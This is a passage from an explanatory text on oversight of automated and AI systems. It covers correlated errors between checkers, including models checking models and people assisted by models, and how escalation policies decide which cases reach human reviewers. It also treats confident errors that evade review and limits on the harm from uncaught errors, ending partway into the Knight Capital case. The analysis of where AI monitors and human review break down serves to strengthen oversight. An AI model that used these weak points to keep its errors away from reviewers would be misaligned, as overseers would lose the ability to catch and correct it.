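Nuclear engineers have quantified this problem since the 1980s. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a widely used method from a 1983 handbook, has five levels of *dependence*, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. An analyst chooses a level based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. THERP's equations then give the chance that the second task fails if the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out these equations, in which k is the chance that the second task would fail by itself.

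Suppose that a physician and a pharmacist each miss one error in ten, so k = 0.1:

| Dependence | Chance that the second check misses, given that the first did | With k = 0.1 | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Low dependence makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when the people are very reliable. If k is 0.001, the low-dependence equation gives 0.051, so the second check fails 51 times as often as it would by itself. The fuel company multiplied two error rates of 1 in 1,000 to get one in a million. Even low dependence would have raised that result to 51 in a million.

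The three middle equations each raise the second check's failure rate from k towards 1, by 5% of the gap for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high. If the two checks have equal miss rates, this fraction of the gap equals φ, so a φ of 0.41 falls between moderate and high dependence.

Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for these percentages. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated them from records of students raising a reactor's power from 2% to 50% on a simplified nuclear simulator. They used students because professional operators made too few mistakes on the simulator. They looked at how often a student who failed one step also failed a particular later step.

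Yang and Park's eight pairs of steps gave estimates from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's figure for moderate dependence. However, each estimate is based on just 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. For one of the two estimates of 100%, only one student failed the first step, and that student also failed the second. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, so if the researchers left out pairs with none, the estimates are too high.

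Yang and Park also could not measure k, because they believed every step in the data was already somewhat influenced by earlier ones. They used 0.001 (0.1%), a value from another nuclear method called SPAR-H. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain that this figure represents very simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The students failed the first steps of the eight pairs between 6% and 33% of the time, so their true k was probably much higher. If it was 20%, the lowest of the eight estimates would drop to zero.

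These data also concern one person doing two things in a row, not a second person checking the first, as when a pharmacist checks a physician's order. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary and are adding more data. For now, analysts can use THERP's equations to see how much a conclusion depends on assuming independence. They may find, for example, that a system is safe enough only at zero dependence, even if nobody knows the right level.

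### Two nurses and one answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. The second nurse is supposed to work out independently whether the drug, dose and patient are right. But the first nurse often says something like "this is 5 milligrams for bed 12, can you check it?" Researchers call this a *primed* check, because the second nurse hears the answer before looking.

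In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses completed one for 94% of these, with a primed check for 3,296 doses and an independent check for only 36 (1%). The other 231 doses got an incomplete check or none.

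Where the rules required a double-check, the error rate was about the same whether or not anyone did one. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per thousand doses checked.

For the other 1,577 doses, the check was optional. Nurses chose to do one 416 times, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because something looks odd gets a more thoughtful answer than one who asks because the rules require it. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway, and an observational study can't separate these explanations. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because there were so few.

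*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent. A later review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warns that recorded checks may not have been properly carried out, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and fewer than half checked the dose.

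### Programs that fail together

Keeping the two nurses apart would remove one source of shared error. Software engineers once hoped that separation would be enough. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

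In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two universities to write programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it through a million more.

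Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, so sharing a teacher doesn't explain them.

One of the shared faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can decide this from the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. Several students handled only one of the two cases. They had not copied each other, but the mistake was easy to make. The student with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the shared mistakes.

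Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, trace the theory behind this to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that inputs can be hard for everyone. A hospital example shows how this works. Suppose half of the orders are easy and half are hard. The model makes an error in 1% of the easy orders and 9% of the hard ones. The physician misses 10% of the errors in easy orders and 50% in hard ones. On average, the model errs 5% of the time and the physician misses 30%, so multiplying the averages suggests that 1.5% of all orders will be wrong and get through. The real figure is

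(0.01 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.023,

or 2.3%. The model and the physician have not influenced each other at all, but about half as many errors again get through because both struggle with the same orders.

Critics disputed the 1986 experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment covered one small program. Its result meant that engineers can't calculate the benefit of N-version programming by multiplying failure rates, but not that the method never helps.

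Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. Both programs failed at least once in 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

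Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Much of the average gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which contributed 218 of the 387. If the failures had been independent, a vote among three would have failed less than once per million tests on average. A second or third version protects well against faults unique to one version but poorly against faults that many versions share.

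### AI models that check AI models

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, because it is fast and cheap. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, so choosing a checker from another company seems to add little protection. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so as models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

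*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors undermine a majority vote. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Wrong answers often outvoted correct ones because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Agreement between the models was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent.

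The results for code are a little better. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages. Its main result, as summarised by Ghanem in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), was that a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

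A second check could also use the models' internal activity instead of their answers, since two models might reach the same wrong answer in different ways. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested this on 15 models that judged whether claims were true. The correlation between the errors in their answers was 0.25. The researchers also trained *probes*, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Using probes instead of answers reduced the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, at the same overall acceptance rate. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors had a correlation of 0.28 and so were no more independent than those in the answers.

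### When people check a model

People and language models learn in different ways, so a person's mistakes should overlap less with a model's than another model's mistakes would. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), using 3,957 items from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and whether a statement about a culture was true. The raters were 416 online workers, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

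The people were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different ones:

| | Share of items |
|---|---|
| People right, Sonnet wrong | 12.7% |
| People wrong, Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

Both were wrong on 22.0% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would still have been right on the other 78.0%. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.41 for people paired with a model and 0.60 for the two models.

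People were therefore a more useful second check on Sonnet than Gemini was, even though they were less accurate than either model on the test items. Someone choosing a second checker by accuracy alone would have picked Gemini. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. In one group of household tasks, they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that they would have allowed.

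Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of model assistance for raters, both meant to keep the raters thinking. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and with none marked as preferred. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
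| Sonnet's candidate answers: people right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers: people right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: people right overall | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: people right where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. The published figures imply that the correlation (φ) between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62, and between people's errors and Gemini's from about 0.41 to 0.68. With help, people's errors matched the model's about as closely as a second model's would.

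In one example, a chatbot told a user they were "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then said that it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked without help recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's list of candidate answers included both this answer and a wrong one, and two of the three raters who saw the list chose the wrong one. Across the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

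These comparisons have an important weakness because Shi and colleagues collected the ratings with and without help in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. For two of the datasets, the assisting models also lacked the web search that the benchmarked models had, so the advice raters saw sometimes differed from the answer used for comparison. That probably contributed to a fall of 26 points on one set of factual questions. But the drop in corrections appears with both methods, and it fits the experiments on automation bias in the previous section.

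If people and models make different mistakes, a system could keep both answers and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried this by *routing*, in which a rule picks the person's or the model's answer for each item, usually by comparing their confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two sources, even with whichever rule did best on the test items.

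Some combinations helped, but no method helped consistently. The rules failed largely because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, and agreement among the three raters did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks, the raters were unanimously right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on every attempt, but the rule broke the tie in Sonnet's favour. With Gemini, one rule learned to always choose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

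Shi and colleagues chose difficult datasets, excluding those on which models scored above 70%. The raters were not specialists, and both models are weaker than today's best. A φ of 0.41 may therefore be wrong for a physician who checks drug orders. The drop in corrections is more likely to carry over, since it requires only that the checker see the model's answer and find it plausible.

### Measuring independence

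Ghanem concludes from findings like these that independence is a property of a pair of checkers, not of either one alone. A pharmacist's errors may be independent of one model's errors but closely correlated with another's. Organisational separation doesn't guarantee independence either. Standards for checking software have long called for a reviewer from a separate organisation with separate management and funding, but two such organisations may use the same AI model and miss the same errors.

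Ghanem proposes measuring independence with a ratio. In the hospital, it would be the physician's miss rate on the model's errors divided by the miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose the physician misses 20 of 100 errors planted by pharmacists, but 50 of 100 errors made by the model. The ratio is then 2.5, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean independence. If the hospital tested the physician only with planted errors, it would estimate the miss rate on the model's errors at 20% instead of 50%.

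To calculate the ratio, the hospital has to find the model's errors without relying on the physician whose misses it wants to count. It could have specialists check a random sample of orders against the original records, which is slow and expensive. Ghanem also recommends new measurements whenever the model changes, and separate ratios for different kinds of error, because a physician might be independent of the model on wrong doses but not on missing drugs.

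Ghanem thinks the way a workplace organises a review can easily destroy its independence, because a person who reads the machine's verdict first no longer has a separate opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. It is a conceptual paper with no new experiment and presents this loss of independence as a hypothesis to test. The double-checking study and the fall in corrections that Shi and colleagues found are both consistent with that hypothesis.

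### Making checks less dependent

Giving the second checker different information is probably the most direct remedy. A pharmacist who asks the patient what they take at home, instead of reading the same summary as the physician, may notice what the summary left out. Even using different parts of the display for the two steps may help. Yang and Park estimated that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower with this arrangement, though their samples are too small to put much weight on the figure.

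The second checker should also not know the first answer. For example, a nurse can calculate a dose from the prescription and write it down before hearing a colleague's figure. This adds little if the nurse then changes the answer to match, as in the heart-sound experiment, so someone else should settle any disagreement. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

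A check that works by a different method can be more independent than another reader. Ghanem's example is software tools that test a program for memory errors. These tools don't share a language model's assumptions about what normal code looks like. The hospital's weekly limit on a drug has the same advantage over a second model that reads the order, but only for one kind of error.

Designers can also give checkers different jobs. In theory, this can catch more errors than independent checks would, because φ is negative if one checker is good at exactly what the other misses. A physician might concentrate on whether the drug suits the illness while a pharmacist concentrates on the dose and schedule. The risk is that only one person is looking closely for each kind of error, so if the pharmacist is rushed, nobody checks the schedule carefully.

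None of this helps if the source everyone checks against is wrong. Ron and colleagues found that some of their programs failed together because the specification was ambiguous, and more programs written from it would have had the same problem. In the hospital, the equivalent is an incorrect medication list. Calling the patient's family doctor to confirm the list would probably prevent more harm than having a third person read the order.

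## Which cases should go to a person?

A hospital can't phone the family doctor about every order, so it needs an *oversight policy*, a rule for which cases a person sees and when. Passing a case from the automated component to a person is called *escalation*.

Two policies can demand the same amount of human work and leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong, and the hospital can afford to have a person review 300. The person gets 90% of those right, so 30 end up wrong whichever 300 they are. What varies is how many errors are in the 700 cases that nobody reviews:

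| | 300 well-chosen cases | 300 random cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors among the 300 | 140 | 60 |
| Model's errors among the other 700 | 60 | 140 |
| Cases still wrong after review | 30 | 30 |
| Errors remaining | 90 | 170 |

The model's accuracy is 80% and the review burden is 30% in both columns, so neither figure reveals the difference.

Reviewing all 1,000 cases would take over three times as much work as reviewing the good selection and leave slightly more errors, 100 in total. This is because the model is more accurate than the reviewer on the 700 cases outside that selection, getting 640 of them (91%) right. More review therefore isn't always safer, though a reviewer who changed only clear mistakes might wrongly change fewer of the model's right answers.

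### Four ways to choose

Having a person review every case makes sense when there are few cases and each error would do serious harm. It works badly for AI agents because people who must approve many actions tend to check them less carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead recommends requiring human decisions at defined points and loosening the requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

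Reviewing a random sample is a poor way to catch errors, because a sample of 30% of the cases will contain only about 30% of the errors. But it does give a fair estimate of the error rate, including errors that nobody suspected.

Reviewing by stakes means escalating the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must escalate any payment above a set amount. The hospital could send every order for a weekly drug to a specialist pharmacist. This rule works even when the model is completely confident in a wrong order. However, most high-stakes cases may be correct, so reviewers can spend much of their time finding no errors. Many small errors below the limit can also add up.

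The fourth policy is to review the cases where the model's confidence is low. This can concentrate errors in the reviewer's queue, as in the left column of the table, but only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong.

Designers often combine the last two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests escalating when any one of three conditions is met: the agent's estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than the agent may spend on its own.

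### Selective prediction

*Selective prediction* formalizes the practice of reviewing cases when the model is unsure. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the system as a model that produces answers and a selector that either releases each answer or abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. In the example, coverage is 70%, and selective risk is 8.6% with the good selection and 20% with the random one.

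The selector usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. If a model's confidence were 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one, its scores would be badly inflated, but a threshold of 97% would still separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

Accurate probabilities help set the threshold for review. Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes, assumes that every abstention has the same cost. If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, a hospital should review every order with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This is the best policy if the probabilities are right and the cost of abstaining is fixed. The rule doesn't account for whether the reviewer will do better than the model.

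### Learning to defer

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a rare drug interaction, but the physician has a 50% chance. Chow's rule would still escalate the order. *Learning to defer* avoids this by training the selector to count the model's error if the model keeps the case and the person's error if it passes the case on. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers the version with several experts, human or automated, each with its own cost.

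This count is hard to minimise directly because it jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing smoothly, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that their substitute is *consistent*, meaning that any rule that minimises it over all possible rules also makes the best possible decisions about when to defer.

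That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it assumes perfect knowledge of the cases and no limit on the kinds of rule the computer can learn. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) offers a guarantee for restricted kinds of model, but it applies when some available pairing of model and deferral rule would make no errors, and a hospital is unlikely to have such a pairing.

The method also needs records of how the reviewers decide. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) reduces the number of records needed by choosing the examples most useful for learning where the expert goes wrong. Even so, the records describe particular reviewers under particular conditions, and a new night shift may make different mistakes.

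### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* gives a guarantee that holds with a limited number of past cases. Suppose the hospital wants at most 5% of all orders to be both wrong and unreviewed. It collects 999 past orders for which it knows the right answer and finds the loosest threshold at which at most 49 would have been wrong and unreviewed. The method adds one imaginary error to allow for the next order, and (49 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 5%. The chance that the next order is wrong and unreviewed is then at most 5%.

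The theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires that the loss have an upper limit and never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The hospital's measure satisfies both conditions, since reviewing more orders can't create more unreviewed errors. Selective risk can break the second condition, because a stricter threshold sometimes removes more right answers than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such cases.

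The harder assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new order in with the old ones would not change the probabilities. It may fail if the hospital opens a children's ward.

Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over both the past cases that happened to be in the collection and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The hospital could meet its limit overall while 20% of some small group's orders were wrong and unreviewed. The guarantee also covers only what the loss counts, and here the loss excludes the reviewer's own mistakes.

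*CARE* (2026) applies the method to AI summaries of medical documents. One setting controls how much invented content gets through, and the standard theorem covers it. Controlling omissions involves two settings at once, so *CARE* uses a different statistical procedure.

### READY: finding the cheapest policy that works

A hospital buying an AI agent also wants to know how much human review it will have to pay for. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and so benefits if buyers decide they need such tests.

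They define reliability under an oversight policy as the probability that a randomly drawn case ends in success when the agent and its reviewers follow that policy. For a policy that either accepts a finished answer or sends it to a person,

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases.

The good selection in the earlier example gives 0.7 × 0.914 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.91. READY then searches for the cheapest policy that meets a target, which is the one with the fewest reviews if every review costs the same.

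The test used 750 questions about anonymized hospital records. One asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence. Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases in half, used one half to choose a confidence threshold for each of 16 AI systems, and tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability met the target.

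A threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually owes a little of its performance to chance, so each policy was required to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies then met the target on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin.

These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy without review | Share of cases reviewed | Passed? |
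|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Yes, but with no unreviewed work |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No |

Without review, the 16 systems' accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 75.7%. Fourteen systems passed while handling some cases alone, with people reviewing 21.3% to 67.7% of cases. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower end of the estimate was 72.5%. Better reviewers could not have helped it pass, because they would have seen so few of its cases.

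Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but in the 375 test cases GPT-5.4 needed 147 reviews and Sonnet needed 111. Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4.

However, a gap at one target can partly reflect which confidence values the systems happen to use. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and had the same accuracy, but needed far more review. The systems output only certain confidence values, so the threshold can move only in steps, and Qwen's next available step went well past the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values. But Sonnet's advantage over GPT-5.4 persists at a target of 80%, where Sonnet needs 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needs 59.2%.

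Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "not enough data" and "medically ambiguous" answer to a person, whatever the confidence, and using the threshold only for the rest. Those answers were right only about half the time, so this rule needed slightly less review on average (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A hospital should probably try simple rules like this one before relying on confidence alone.

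### The assumption about the reviewer

No person reviewed the escalated cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and the results depend heavily on that number:

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Review needed for Sonnet 5 | Review needed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

If reviewers are perfect, the difference between the two systems almost disappears. If reviewers are 80% accurate, nine of the 16 systems pass only when people review everything. The assumption about reviewer accuracy also means that no policy in the test could exceed 90% reliability.

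The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted right answers reached by a forbidden shortcut as failures, the required review rate was 41.6% for Sonnet and 46.9% for GPT-5.4.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether 90% is realistic. Its reference answers for the same 750 cases are the majority verdicts of three AI models. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases (91%). They agreed in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 (75%) where the models split two to one. In the other six, either the clinicians or the reference answers were wrong.

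In a separate sample of 25 cases, two clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time. Two people who are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree about that often, so 90% may be a fair estimate of a clinician's accuracy on a typical case. But a policy that escalates uncertain answers doesn't send clinicians typical cases. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves, which probably raised their agreement with the models.

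Sonnet's policy would pass if reviewers got at least 68% of its escalated cases right, while GPT-5.4's would need about 81%. These thresholds are more useful than the headline result to a buyer such as a hospital, which can compare them with its own reviewers' accuracy.

### Confident errors

A wrong answer never reaches the reviewer if the model is sure of it. Based on the published figures, about one in six answers that Sonnet's policy accepted without review were wrong. A target of 76% might be good enough for a first pass through old records, but not for drug orders.

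*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often AI systems gave a wrong legal conclusion with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This happened in 31.7% of cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI missed that a court had recalled an earlier ruling but stated a confidence of 10 out of 10, so no usable confidence threshold would have sent the answer to a person. Shi and colleagues found that their own confidence-based rules didn't help on average, and they warn that such rules may keep confidently wrong answers away from human reviewers.

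The usual remedy is to audit a random sample of the accepted cases. If the hospital in the earlier example rechecked 100 of its 700 unreviewed cases, it would expect to find about 9 errors if the cases for review had been selected well and about 20 if they had been selected at random. That difference is large enough to tell a working selection policy from a useless one, though the audit would correct only a seventh of the remaining errors. *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025) used this approach for AI that sorts text into categories. Experts audited 20% of the automatically accepted items and overturned fewer than 5% of those labels.

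Ordinary review of unflagged cases can also catch some of these errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors if the AI found every detectable error, and 17 if it found fewer. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, those numbers rose to 27 and 25, so the results depended less on the AI's ability to spot errors.

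### Changed conditions

A threshold fits the cases and the model the hospital tested. After an update, the model might assign 95% confidence to nearly every case, and almost none would go to review under the old threshold. A change in patients can have a similar effect even if the software stays the same.

READY's test can't detect this problem, because both halves of its data came from the same hospital's records. Chatrath and colleagues therefore call for a new test if the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes materially. If only the target or the cost of a review changes, the old records are enough to recalculate the policy. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses the same weakness in the conformal guarantee.

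Someone also has to notice when conditions change, and individual reviewers often don't, as the heart-sound experiment showed. Regular audits of accepted cases would show if the error rate was rising, and the share of cases escalated each week may give an earlier warning.

### Too many escalations

A policy can also escalate too many cases, because reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 of an agent's actions and then gets steadily worse. Escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating every action let 57% through. With a reviewer who tired after 50 actions, the best escalation rate was 72%. The simulation used an assumed rate of tiring, not measurements of people, so it shows only that the best escalation rate can be below 100%.

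One way to decide is by how many cases people can handle. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, setting its thresholds so that a chosen fraction of test tasks is escalated. It checks for an unclear request at the start and for signs of trouble at every later step. A single later step above a threshold escalates the task, so each threshold for those steps has to be based on the most uncertain step in a whole task. If a designer instead let 5% of individual steps trigger escalation, and the steps were independent, about 64% of 20-step tasks would be escalated.

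A review budget protects reviewers' attention, but it doesn't make the unreviewed cases safe. If the model gets worse, a fixed number of reviews will cover a smaller share of its errors. The hospital therefore needs a way to add reviewers or stop using the model when the queue fills up, and reviews required by its high-stakes rules should not count toward the budget.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

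A good selection makes the reviewer's job harder, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the reviewer in the earlier example gets only 75% of the 300 cases right, as the clinicians' agreement on the split cases might suggest, 75 end up wrong and the total number of errors rises from 90 to 135. The selection may help with vigilance, though, since people find common errors more easily than rare ones, and 47% of the cases sent to the reviewer contain an error, compared with 20% of all cases.

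The SNAP simulation has a related weakness. Flagged cases get no further review, so any error the reviewer fails to correct is permanent. When reviewers corrected 60% of real flagged errors instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions reaching the target with combined review fell to 24.

To find out whether this is happening, the hospital has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases the policy sends them, with specialists checking a sample of the results. Mixing in ordinary cases with known answers would show whether reviewers have started to "correct" orders that were right. If accuracy on the hard cases is low, the hospital may do better to escalate fewer orders and give each one to a specialist with the full chart than to send more to the same tired physician.

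## What limits the harm from an error nobody catches in time?

However well a hospital chooses the cases for review, some errors will take effect before anyone notices them. How much harm they do then depends on how fast the automated component acts, how long people take to stop it, and whether anyone can undo the results. A simple model multiplies these together:

harm = wrong actions per minute × minutes to detect and stop them × harm per action × share that nobody can undo.

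Suppose a shop's AI agent starts paying out wrong refunds at 100 a minute. Staff need 30 minutes to notice and 5 more to stop it, so the agent pays 3,500. If each refund is $20 and the shop never recovers a quarter of them, it loses 3,500 × $20 × 0.25 = $17,500. The shop could reduce the number of wrong refunds in several ways:

| Change | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| None | 3,500 |
| Staff stop the agent in 1 minute instead of 5 | 3,100 |
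| Staff notice in 10 minutes instead of 30 | 1,500 |
| The payment system allows only 10 refunds a minute | 350 |

A faster off switch barely helps if staff take half an hour to notice the problem. A rate limit helps most, and it works even when nobody is watching.

However, a rate limit can also delay detection. Suppose nobody notices the error until 1,000 wrong refunds have gone out and the day's total looks odd. Without the limit, the agent reaches that number in 10 minutes and has issued 1,500 by the time someone stops it 5 minutes later. With the limit, it takes 100 minutes to reach 1,000 and has issued 1,050 when it is stopped. The limit now prevents only 450 wrong refunds instead of 3,150.

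The model also treats every action as equally harmful, but a rate limit can't contain an error that does all its damage in a single action, as a Therac-25 overdose did.

### Knight Capital: fast errors and a slow stop

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of unwanted trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

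Knight used an automatic router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

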